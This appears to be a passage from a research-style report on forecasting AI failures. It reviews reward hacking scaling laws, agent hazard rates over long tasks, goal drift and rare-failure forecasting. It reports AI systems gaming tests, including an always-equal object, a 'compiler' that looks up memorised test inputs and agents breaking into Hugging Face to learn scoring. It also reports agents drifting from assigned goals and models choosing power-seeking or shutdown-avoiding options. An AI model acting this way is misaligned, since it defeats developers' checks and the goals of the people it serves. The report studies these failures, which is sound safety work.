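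Like the formula in the military handbook for electronic parts, this one also adjusts a base rate from past cases with a factor for each condition. The most important factor is an AI's judgement of the data, not a measurement of a process inside the model. As with the handbook, the formula may be unreliable outside the conditions its numbers came from, which were datasets of 1,000 examples and one type of fine-tuning. The multiple-choice questions are also only a substitute for real behaviour. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove risky examples from a dataset, models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

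Forecasting also requires knowing which failure mode to look for. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving some failure modes out of the forecaster's training and checking whether it can still recognise datasets that cause them, but they have not yet done this. This test would be harder and more realistic, because emergent misalignment itself came as a surprise.

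## Can reward hacking be predicted from how strongly a system is optimised?

A forecast of how a model will misbehave can be based on its training data or on the amount of training. A little training on a proxy reward usually makes a model better at what its designers want, but much more of the same training can make it worse. If the turning point followed a law, developers could stop training before reaching it, much as airlines replace a part before its crack reaches the critical length.

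Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, recorded a clear case of reward hacking. They trained a language model on programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests its code passed. The tests were incomplete and had three loopholes. The pass rate on these tests rose to 86%. On a complete set of tests not used for the reward, it peaked at 49% after about 100 training steps, then fell to 12%. One trick was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded.

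### Why the proxy and the true objective part

Luck is part of the reason that optimisation can raise a system's score more than its quality. Many developers use a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Suppose it scores each answer at its true quality plus a random error. The answer with the highest score is probably good, but probably also has a large error in its favour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works this out for normally distributed quality and errors. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, expected quality rises only half as much as the score.

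Random errors of this kind make progress slower than the scores suggest, but they never reverse it. Gao and his co-authors attribute a fall in quality to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the reward model scores them higher. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more doesn't help, and the score keeps rising while the quality drops.

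Designers could avoid this if they had a proxy that never ranked a worse behaviour above a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy hackable if there are two ways of behaving, A and B, for which

proxy(A) > proxy(B) but true(A) < true(B)

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot either always or never cleans a given room. The robot can then raise its score only by cleaning at least one more counted room, which gains the owner enough to offset the one point lost if the robot stops cleaning the kitchen.

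Even that proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, every day, and another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days out of ten. They average 1 and 0.9 points a day on the proxy, but their true values are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or gives everything the same score. Almost no useful proxy meets that condition, and considering only behaviour that scores close to the maximum doesn't help.

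The theorem shows that a bad exchange exists, not that training will lead to it. The definition also counts exchanges that are unlikely to matter in practice. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would have a low proxy reward and a high true one, but training it to wash dishes is very unlikely to produce that behaviour. If designers restrict a system to a finite list of behaviours, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who don't restrict the system this way have to limit how strongly they optimise.

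### The laws of 2022

To find out how much optimisation is too much, researchers need to know the true reward at every stage, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these choices. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

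They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning, the usual name for training on a reward, changes the model's weights instead. They measured the strength of optimisation by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model:

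KL = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability of answer y before optimisation and p(y) is its probability afterwards. Logarithms are natural. If a model used to give a particular answer 1% of the time and now always gives it, KL is log 100, or about 4.6.

With d = √KL, the average gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

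The coefficient α sets how fast the model improves at first, and β how fast the harm builds up. For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so anyone can calculate d without examining the model. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the law gives:

| Answers sampled (n) | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
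| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. Sampling 22,000 answers is no better than sampling six. The best number of answers to sample is very sensitive to β. It would be about 1,400 if β were 0.2, and 43 if β were 0.3. But a developer who sampled 147 answers would still get 96% of the best gain in either case, because the curve is flat near its peak. In the reinforcement learning law, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

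Whether the region between the peak and zero counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the behaviour of some base model. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates its definition, hacking occurs only if maximising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base model's. In the example, this happens only beyond d = 4, although the true reward starts falling at d = 2.

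Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the result well when they then sampled 60,000 answers. The extrapolation was smaller than it looks, because sampling sixty times as many answers raised d, the measure of optimisation strength, only from 2.4 to 3.2. The formula's coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, so the researchers could predict the height of the peak for different sizes.

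The exact form of the curves is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. Two curves that agree over the measured range can still imply different amounts of further training before serious harm occurs.

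Gao and colleagues also used their law to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh ratings. If developers split a run into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each, the estimated final gain rises by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, the gain is about 1.4 for one stage and about 3.2 for four. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances add up, which the researchers did not test.

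### How much data a given amount of optimisation needs

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a proxy safer to optimise, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL budget, the furthest the developer lets the language model move from its starting point.

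The formula comes from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. On average, the best of m draws is at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the gain the data can support is limited to that of the best of those answers, which grows as √(log M). The budget sets a separate limit, which grows as √K, because a model that stays close to its starting point can only favour good answers so much. The lower of the two limits applies, so once K exceeds log M, the data cannot improve the model further and more optimisation mostly risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

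A safe budget is therefore roughly log M. To double it, a developer has to square the amount of data, because 2 log M = log M². A thousand comparisons would support a budget of about 6.9, and a million would support about 13.8. The greatest possible gain would then rise by only 41%, since it depends on the square root of the budget. In the full theory, comparisons count only if they are relevant to the question. Even in the simplest case, the upper and lower bounds leave the safe budget uncertain by a factor of about two, so a developer can use the rule to scale optimisation with data but not to decide exactly when to stop.

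To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded each proxy's highest true gain at any n. A curve based on √(log M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak gain. When they added noise that changed about a third of the comparisons, the curve accounted for about 95% to 96%. They got similar results with an idealised form of reinforcement learning.

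These fits are close, but other formulas could fit about as well. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on plain log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for the square root. A 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40%, so many gently rising curves would look similar. The researchers also let each curve start at any height, although the theory predicts strict proportionality. They found each peak by looking at the gold scores, and did not test the harder task of choosing K in advance from M alone, as a developer might have to.

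### Sudden changes

Smooth curves are useful for prediction only if behaviour keeps changing smoothly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases where it changed abruptly. They built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, treating a larger network as a stronger optimiser. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly.

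In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the network for the average speed of all the cars. Small networks let the cars merge. Larger ones stopped them on the ramp, so the traffic on the highway never had to slow down. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 60 miles an hour, and letting one more merge would slow them all to 55. If the extra car stays on the ramp, it never reaches its destination, but the average speed is 57 instead of 55.

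Someone who had seen only the small networks would have had no reason to expect this, because those networks all merged. Checking that the proxy usually agreed with the true reward would not have helped either, since the two were strongly correlated in most of the simulations. In the video game, some networks earned a high proxy reward through a software bug that stopped their plane at the start of the level. A developer would have to know about the bug to predict that.

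The smooth curves of Gao and colleagues are averages over many questions, which can hide jumps like these. One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the chosen answer was a sponge. With 100, it was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. With 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score had recovered. The gold model scored the pothole above the correct answer, a sponge, by 0.55 to 0.48, so the "true" reward in this experiment was not always right either.

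### Larger models hack less, but they still hack

Newer experiments with language models point the other way from the traffic simulation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A better one also looked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model judged how many of the responses were reward hacking:

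| Model size (billions of weights) | Form-only reward | Reward with answer check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 | 18.3% | 11.9% |

With the form-only reward, hacking fell by more than half between 2 and 8 billion weights. It hardly changed with another fourfold increase in size, although the earlier trend would have brought it down to about 9%. The judge also rated 54.9% of the largest model's responses worse than those of the same model before reinforcement learning. Improving the reward reduced hacking at every size. But hacking rose again at every size when Yao and colleagues added a bonus for mentioning things in the image and checked for these mentions by keyword, because a model could earn the bonus without using the image properly.

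Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found a similar pattern in coding agents. They gave the agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser to an operating system. Visible tests, which the agents worked towards, checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores was smaller for more capable models, but none closed it, and giving the agents more attempts did not reliably reduce it.

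The gap at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it would predict any single run poorly. The gap also mixes cheating with ordinary failure. One agent plainly cheated by producing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. Another agent might implement each feature without cheating but fail to make the features work together, and Zhao and colleagues would count that as reward hacking too.

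The effect of model size may depend on whether a system can get the top score without cheating. In SpecBench, a correct program passes all the visible tests, so a more capable agent has less need to cheat. Blocking the ramp in the traffic simulation scored better than any honest driving, and a more capable network was more likely to find that strategy. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also hacked less under the form-only reward for image questions, which favoured refusals. Size can also reverse the effect of a remedy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that a method meant to make a model's answers more consistent reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models of 7 to 20 billion weights, but in none of the ten runs at 70 billion, where hacking rose by 23 percentage points on average.

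### Comparison with the law of crack growth

Like the Paris law for crack growth, the laws for reward hacking are curves fitted to test data. Their main weakness is their measure of optimisation, d, which is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. A given stress intensity range produces about the same crack growth in different parts made of the same material, but two models with the same d can be in very different states, as can two aircraft with the same number of flights. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same benefit or harm, and they advise against using it to compare methods. A small, targeted change to a model could greatly alter its behaviour, while a large change could be unrelated to the reward.

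The training algorithm also matters. Yao and colleagues ran a stress test in which one exact refusal phrase earned a large reward and every other response was penalised. Across three model sizes, the hacking rate was 48% to 53% with the GRPO algorithm and 67% to 68% with RLOO.

A developer would also need to know the true reward to fit the coefficients. In the scaling-law experiments, the true reward came from another network, the gold model, which researchers could query as often as they liked. Real developers have a limited number of human ratings, and the raters can be mistaken. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between the gold model's choices and what people want. If the gold model and the proxy share an error, optimisation can exploit it without lowering the gold model's score.

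Even a perfect forecast of how far the average score will fall would not identify the exploit, because padded answers, needless refusals or a few dangerous actions could all produce the same fall. The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts exploits by target: surface features (such as length), the reasoning behind an answer, the judge, or the tests and tools around the model. In Gao's experiments the models only wrote text for a fixed reward model to score, so they had no tests or tools to tamper with. Gao's curves also don't cover any wider misbehaviour that a model picks up from learning to hack.

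Gao and colleagues thought their laws might fail once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which they believed the models of 2022 were too weak to do. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how their test was scored, which was well outside the range of those experiments. Within that range, a developer who keeps the same training method and type of reward model can use the laws to decide roughly how many answers to sample or how many ratings to buy. The developer would still need to test the finished model separately before release, as Skalse and colleagues recommend for any system trained on a learned reward.

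## Do AI agents become more likely to fail the longer they run?

The laws for reward hacking concern training, but an agent can also fail partway through a job while its weights stay fixed. If its hazard rate rose during the job, like that of a part with a growing crack, operators would have a reason to restart long runs. Most of the evidence comes from records of how often agents finish tasks of different lengths.

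### Time horizons and half-lives

METR tests agents on software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, and measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to this pattern. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured in human working time, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon may spend much less than ten hours on a ten-hour task.

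Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. Its chance of failing in the next minute of human work would be the same however far it had got, which is what the electronics handbooks assume about parts. The success rate on a task of length t would then be

success rate = 0.5^(t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. The longest task that the agent can complete with success rate p is T × ln p / ln 0.5. If T is 10 hours, the agent's horizon is about 3.2 hours at 80% success and under 9 minutes at 99%. It would complete a 20-hour task only 25% of the time, because it would have to get through ten hours twice.

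Ord suggested that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and that agents rarely recover from a mistake in any of them. His curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. It did not fit people. They had about a 50% success rate on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would give them about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but they still managed more than 20%. (Ord's text gives 6% for the constant-hazard prediction, which doesn't follow from his formula.)

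Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted the Weibull distribution to METR's data, and its shape parameter, k, was below 1 for every model, which implies a falling hazard. Most agents had a k of about 0.6, and people had about 0.37. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, the change makes a large difference:

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
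|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 99% success | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Horizon at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

Estimates of the 99% horizon are unreliable in any case. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this success rate, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

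### Why the curve cannot show a falling hazard

METR's curve combines tasks that differ in difficulty as well as length. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are hard, with a hazard of 1.0 per hour, and half are easy, with a hazard of 0.1. The average hazard starts at 0.55. After three hours the agent has survived 5% of the hard tasks and 74% of the easy ones, so the average hazard among the survivors is about 0.16. The average falls because the remaining tasks are mostly easy, even though the hazard within each task stays constant. The early part of the bathtub curve falls for the same reason.

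Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In November 2026 Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved how general the problem is. METR's curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

where β sets how steeply success declines. Zhao showed that if β is 1 or less, some mixture of constant hazards reproduces the curve exactly. If tasks may differ in difficulty, so does any within-task Weibull shape k that is at least as large as β. A curve with β = 0.8 could therefore come from tasks whose hazard falls (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). The same holds for a Weibull curve, so the fitted value of 0.6 shows only that the true k is 0.6 or more. Better measurements of the curve wouldn't help.

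### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once can help show how much tasks differ in difficulty. In the example, an agent that attempts each three-hour task twice succeeds both times on about 28% of them. If all three-hour tasks were equally difficult, with the same average success rate, it would succeed twice on only 16%. Real tasks differ a great deal. Khanal and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but on only 25% in all eight attempts. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded all eight times on about 2%.

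In the example, 28% is also the success rate for single attempts at six-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, getting through three hours twice is exactly as hard as getting through six hours once. If the hazard fell during a task, the matching task would be longer than six hours, because the extra hours would be safer than the early ones. If it rose, the matching task would be shorter. In Zhao's model, the success rate for two attempts at length t equals the rate for one attempt at length

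2^(1/k) × t

This is 3.2 times as long if k is 0.6, twice as long if k is 1, and 1.4 times as long if k is 2.

Zhao applied the method to METR's records of individual runs, in an older release with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. No model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard, though this does not rule out a decline. In the older release, the intervals for the five strongest models lay entirely on the rising side. GPT-5's matching task was about 1.2 times as long, whereas a constant hazard implies twice as long. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest models showed a rise when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when the analysis included only tasks that people had timed.

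These results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. The mixture of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, METR's curve must have the right form, and METR must not have chosen which tasks to rerun based on their results. Runs of the same task must also be independent. If a server fault ruined two runs launched together, the matching failures would look like evidence of a rising hazard, so Zhao relied on runs from different batches for the older release.

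Even if all this holds, the hazard may not rise within a task. Concluding that it does means assuming that a three-hour task is like the first three hours of a longer one, and METR did not run the same task at several lengths. Difficulty for agents may instead grow faster than the time a task takes a person. The kind of work also matters. Khanal and colleagues scored ten models, giving partial credit for unfinished work. The average score for software tasks fell from 0.90 on those that take a person five minutes or less to 0.44 on those that take two hours or more, while the score for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

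Zhao's proof is more secure than the reanalysis because it follows from established results in survival statistics. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports personally checking the derivation after AI assistants did much of it.

### A controlled test of longer tasks

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varied the number of steps in otherwise similar tasks, over 10,664 runs with nine models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which were old by then. The tasks were synthetic and involved keeping account balances, tracking a variable, editing a string of characters, or following a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. A simulator supplied the right answer to each, so nobody had to judge the results.

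If each step succeeds with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H, which is Ord's half-life counted in steps. This formula fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. On the hidden chain, though, some models did well up to a certain length and then failed abruptly:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
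| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-step chains. If its chance of failing had been the same at every step, it should have completed about 75% of sixteen-step chains, but it completed only 13%. However, the smaller Qwen model did better at sixteen steps than at four, and all the percentages are consistent with only about 15 attempts at each length, so any single figure is weak evidence.

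Mittal also found that per-step accuracy in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and interpreted this as a rising hazard. But accuracy can fall even if the hazard is constant. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from an error, so many of the later wrong steps would have followed from earlier ones. An agent that never recovers and has a constant 2% chance of making its first error at each step would be right 98% of the time at step 1 but only 55% at step 30. To measure the hazard, Mittal would need the error rate among runs with no errors so far.

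The study's forecasts for well-known benchmarks do not follow from its formula. Mittal takes the mean per-step reliability, 0.61, and predicts a success rate of 0.42 for tasks of eight steps and 0.24 for tasks of a hundred. But raising 0.61 to the number of steps gives about 0.02 for eight steps and effectively zero for a hundred. Averaging separate forecasts for each model and task could produce higher numbers, because the most reliable combinations would dominate the average for long tasks, but Mittal describes a different calculation.

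The experiment is more useful for judging whether a long history causes the failures. Some agents saw their full history, while others saw a shortened one with the current state carried forward. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by about half with the shortened one. Shortening the history therefore made the decline steeper, perhaps because it removed the agent's own earlier reasoning. Khanal and colleagues tried adding to the history by giving agents an extra memory of past events, but this did not improve any of the ten models on long tasks.

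### Goal drift within a run

An agent can also carry out every step competently and still end up pursuing the wrong goal. In *Technical Report*, the 2025 study of simulated share traders, Rauno Arike and colleagues told agents that their main goal was to reduce emissions, but that they should maximise profit until they reached a target. The researchers then measured how fully the agents returned to the main goal. If an agent would normally put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies but put in only 60% after the profit phase, its drift score was 0.2.

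Drift increased with the length of the profit phase, but the amount varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64, when its record contained more than 90,000 tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads). Agents were more likely to keep the wrong shares they already owned than to buy more.

Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the original instructions caused the drift. They replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the messages the agents had received but replaced the agents' replies with meaningless sentences. The more meaningless replies the record contained, the more the agents failed to trade as instructed. They took this as evidence that drift comes partly from agents continuing earlier patterns, but most of the correlations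 with the original drift were not statistically significant.

When the newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then continued its own run after the experimenters rewrote its original instructions to make emissions the goal. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched. A model's tendency to obey its original instructions over a later contradictory message poorly predicted whether it would drift.

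"Goal drift" may also refer to several processes. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for a temporary subgoal that takes over, as when an agent keeps searching for information it already has. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes binding drift, in which the agent still has its goal but loses track of what the goal refers to, from commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from the text it is working from. Repeating the goal might fix commitment drift but not binding drift. Measuring drift also requires distinguishing it from sensible adaptation. A military planning agent should change its priorities when new intelligence arrives, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators have no agreed criterion for when such a change counts as drift.

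### Do errors become less consistent?

Drifting agents pursue some goal, even if it is the wrong one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how often models fail without any consistent aim. They ran each question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a model's tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and variance is the scatter between runs. The paper defines incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. In multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety tests, incoherence was higher when models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. The paper concludes that failures of highly capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

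Incoherence, the share of an agent's error that comes from variance, can rise as the agent becomes more reliable. Suppose a program has to pass one test, scored 1 or 0. An agent that passes 10% of the time has an error of 0.9, of which 0.81 is bias and 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence is 10%. An agent that passes 90% of the time has the same variance but a bias of only 0.01, so its error is 0.1 and its incoherence is 90%. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar objection, that a high share of variance is not reassuring if it doesn't measure how dangerous the remaining bias is, and *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the paper's conclusion.

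Hägele and colleagues partly avoided this problem by splitting the runs of each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but incoherence was substantially higher in the longer runs. However, models may have reasoned for longer because they had become confused, and allowing them more reasoning reduced incoherence somewhat.

### Is this wear?

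An agent's working record is the closest thing it has to accumulated damage, but some models returned to their goal without help, whereas a cracked lug never repairs itself. The filler experiment also confirms that the length of a run is a poor measure of damage, since the amount an agent had read mattered much less than what the record contained.

Nobody has yet shown that the hazard generally rises during a run. If it is constant, restarting an agent that has made no mistakes gains nothing, like replacing a sound part that doesn't wear out. Checking the work can help either way. Suppose an agent with a 10-hour half-life does a 10-hour job in ten equal parts, each with a 93% chance of success. If a perfect check after each part let the agent retry that part once if it failed, the chance of completing the whole job would rise from 50% to about 96%.

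That calculation assumes that a retry has the same chance of success as a first attempt. Retries work well against random errors but not against consistent ones, and an agent that fails at part of a job will often fail at it again. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

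## Can rare failures, and those of larger models, be forecast from smaller tests?

Developers usually test an AI model on hundreds or thousands of questions, but its users may send it billions. Developers also run many experiments on small models, because large ones cost too much to train repeatedly. Both practices require extrapolation. Heavier use doesn't change a model's weights, but a larger model is a different network and may fail in different ways.

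### Why rare failures become certain

Suppose a model misbehaves in one use out of a million, independently each time. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is one in a million. In a test of 1,000 questions, that chance is about 0.1%, so the test would almost certainly miss the problem. In a million uses it is 63%. In a billion uses there would be about 1,000 failures, and the chance of having none is about e^(−1000), which is zero for any practical purpose.

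A clean test is therefore weak evidence that a failure is rare enough. If a model passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a thousand clean answers, the rate could still be 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion uses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean answers.

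Real uses are not fully independent, so failures may arrive in bursts, but their average number stays the same.

### Forecasting from the worst test questions

A test that records only pass or fail loses information, because a model can answer a question safely 9,999 times and dangerously the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each question's chance of getting a dangerous answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They used the highest values to forecast what would happen with many more questions.

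They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score that rises with p:

score = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. They extend the line to a share of one in 100,000 to forecast the score of the worst question among 100,000. The method is based on extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood.

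A straight line means that −log p for the worst question shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third:

| Number of questions | −log₁₀ p for the worst one | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 60 |
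| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 1 in 15 |

A developer with 1,000 test questions could measure the first two rows and forecast the rest. None of the test questions would look dangerous, but a million questions would probably include one that produced the behaviour about once in 15 tries. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one bad answer across many questions could also be high when no question produced bad answers often.

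To check their forecasts, they generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of those misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was under 0.02. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of the worst ten.

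Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which a program can calculate directly from the model's output probabilities. But a useful answer could take many other forms. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each question and counted how many contained a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst question would produce such answers more than half the time.

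The researchers also tested the method on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. When no instructions in the test set had made the model choose the bad option, the forecast of its highest probability of doing so was off by 0.14 on average. The simpler method was off by 0.18, so the improvement here was modest.

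Like benchmark scores, these forecasts hold only for questions like those in the test, and attackers adapt their questions to the model. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during real use, which would reduce this problem. They also did not test extrapolations beyond a factor of a thousand, and forecasting from a thousand test questions to a billion uses requires a factor of a million.

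Rare failures are harder to measure in agents. If a task takes an agent an hour, detecting a one-in-10,000 chance of misbehaviour by repetition would take roughly 10,000 hours for that task alone. A program also can't calculate the chance directly, as it could for a particular sentence, because tampering with a timer is a series of actions.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A larger language model's training loss, which is its average error in predicting text, is easy to forecast because it falls as a power law as model size, data and computing power increase. Some of these trends span more than seven powers of ten (Canale, 2026, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*). But an average over all kinds of text doesn't show when a model will acquire a particular skill. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models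 lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). Suppose an answer counts as right only if all ten words are right. If the chance of getting each word right rises from 50% to 80% to 95% as models grow, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The score hardly changes at first and then rises sharply, although the underlying skill improved steadily.

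Later work supported parts of both views. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marks on multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigned to the correct choice. These measures still improved suddenly once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) attributed some apparent jumps to comparing too few models. A steep but smooth curve can look like a break when only five models cover a huge range of sizes. With more models, it was often possible to forecast where an ability would start to improve rapidly, using only models that did slightly better than guessing.

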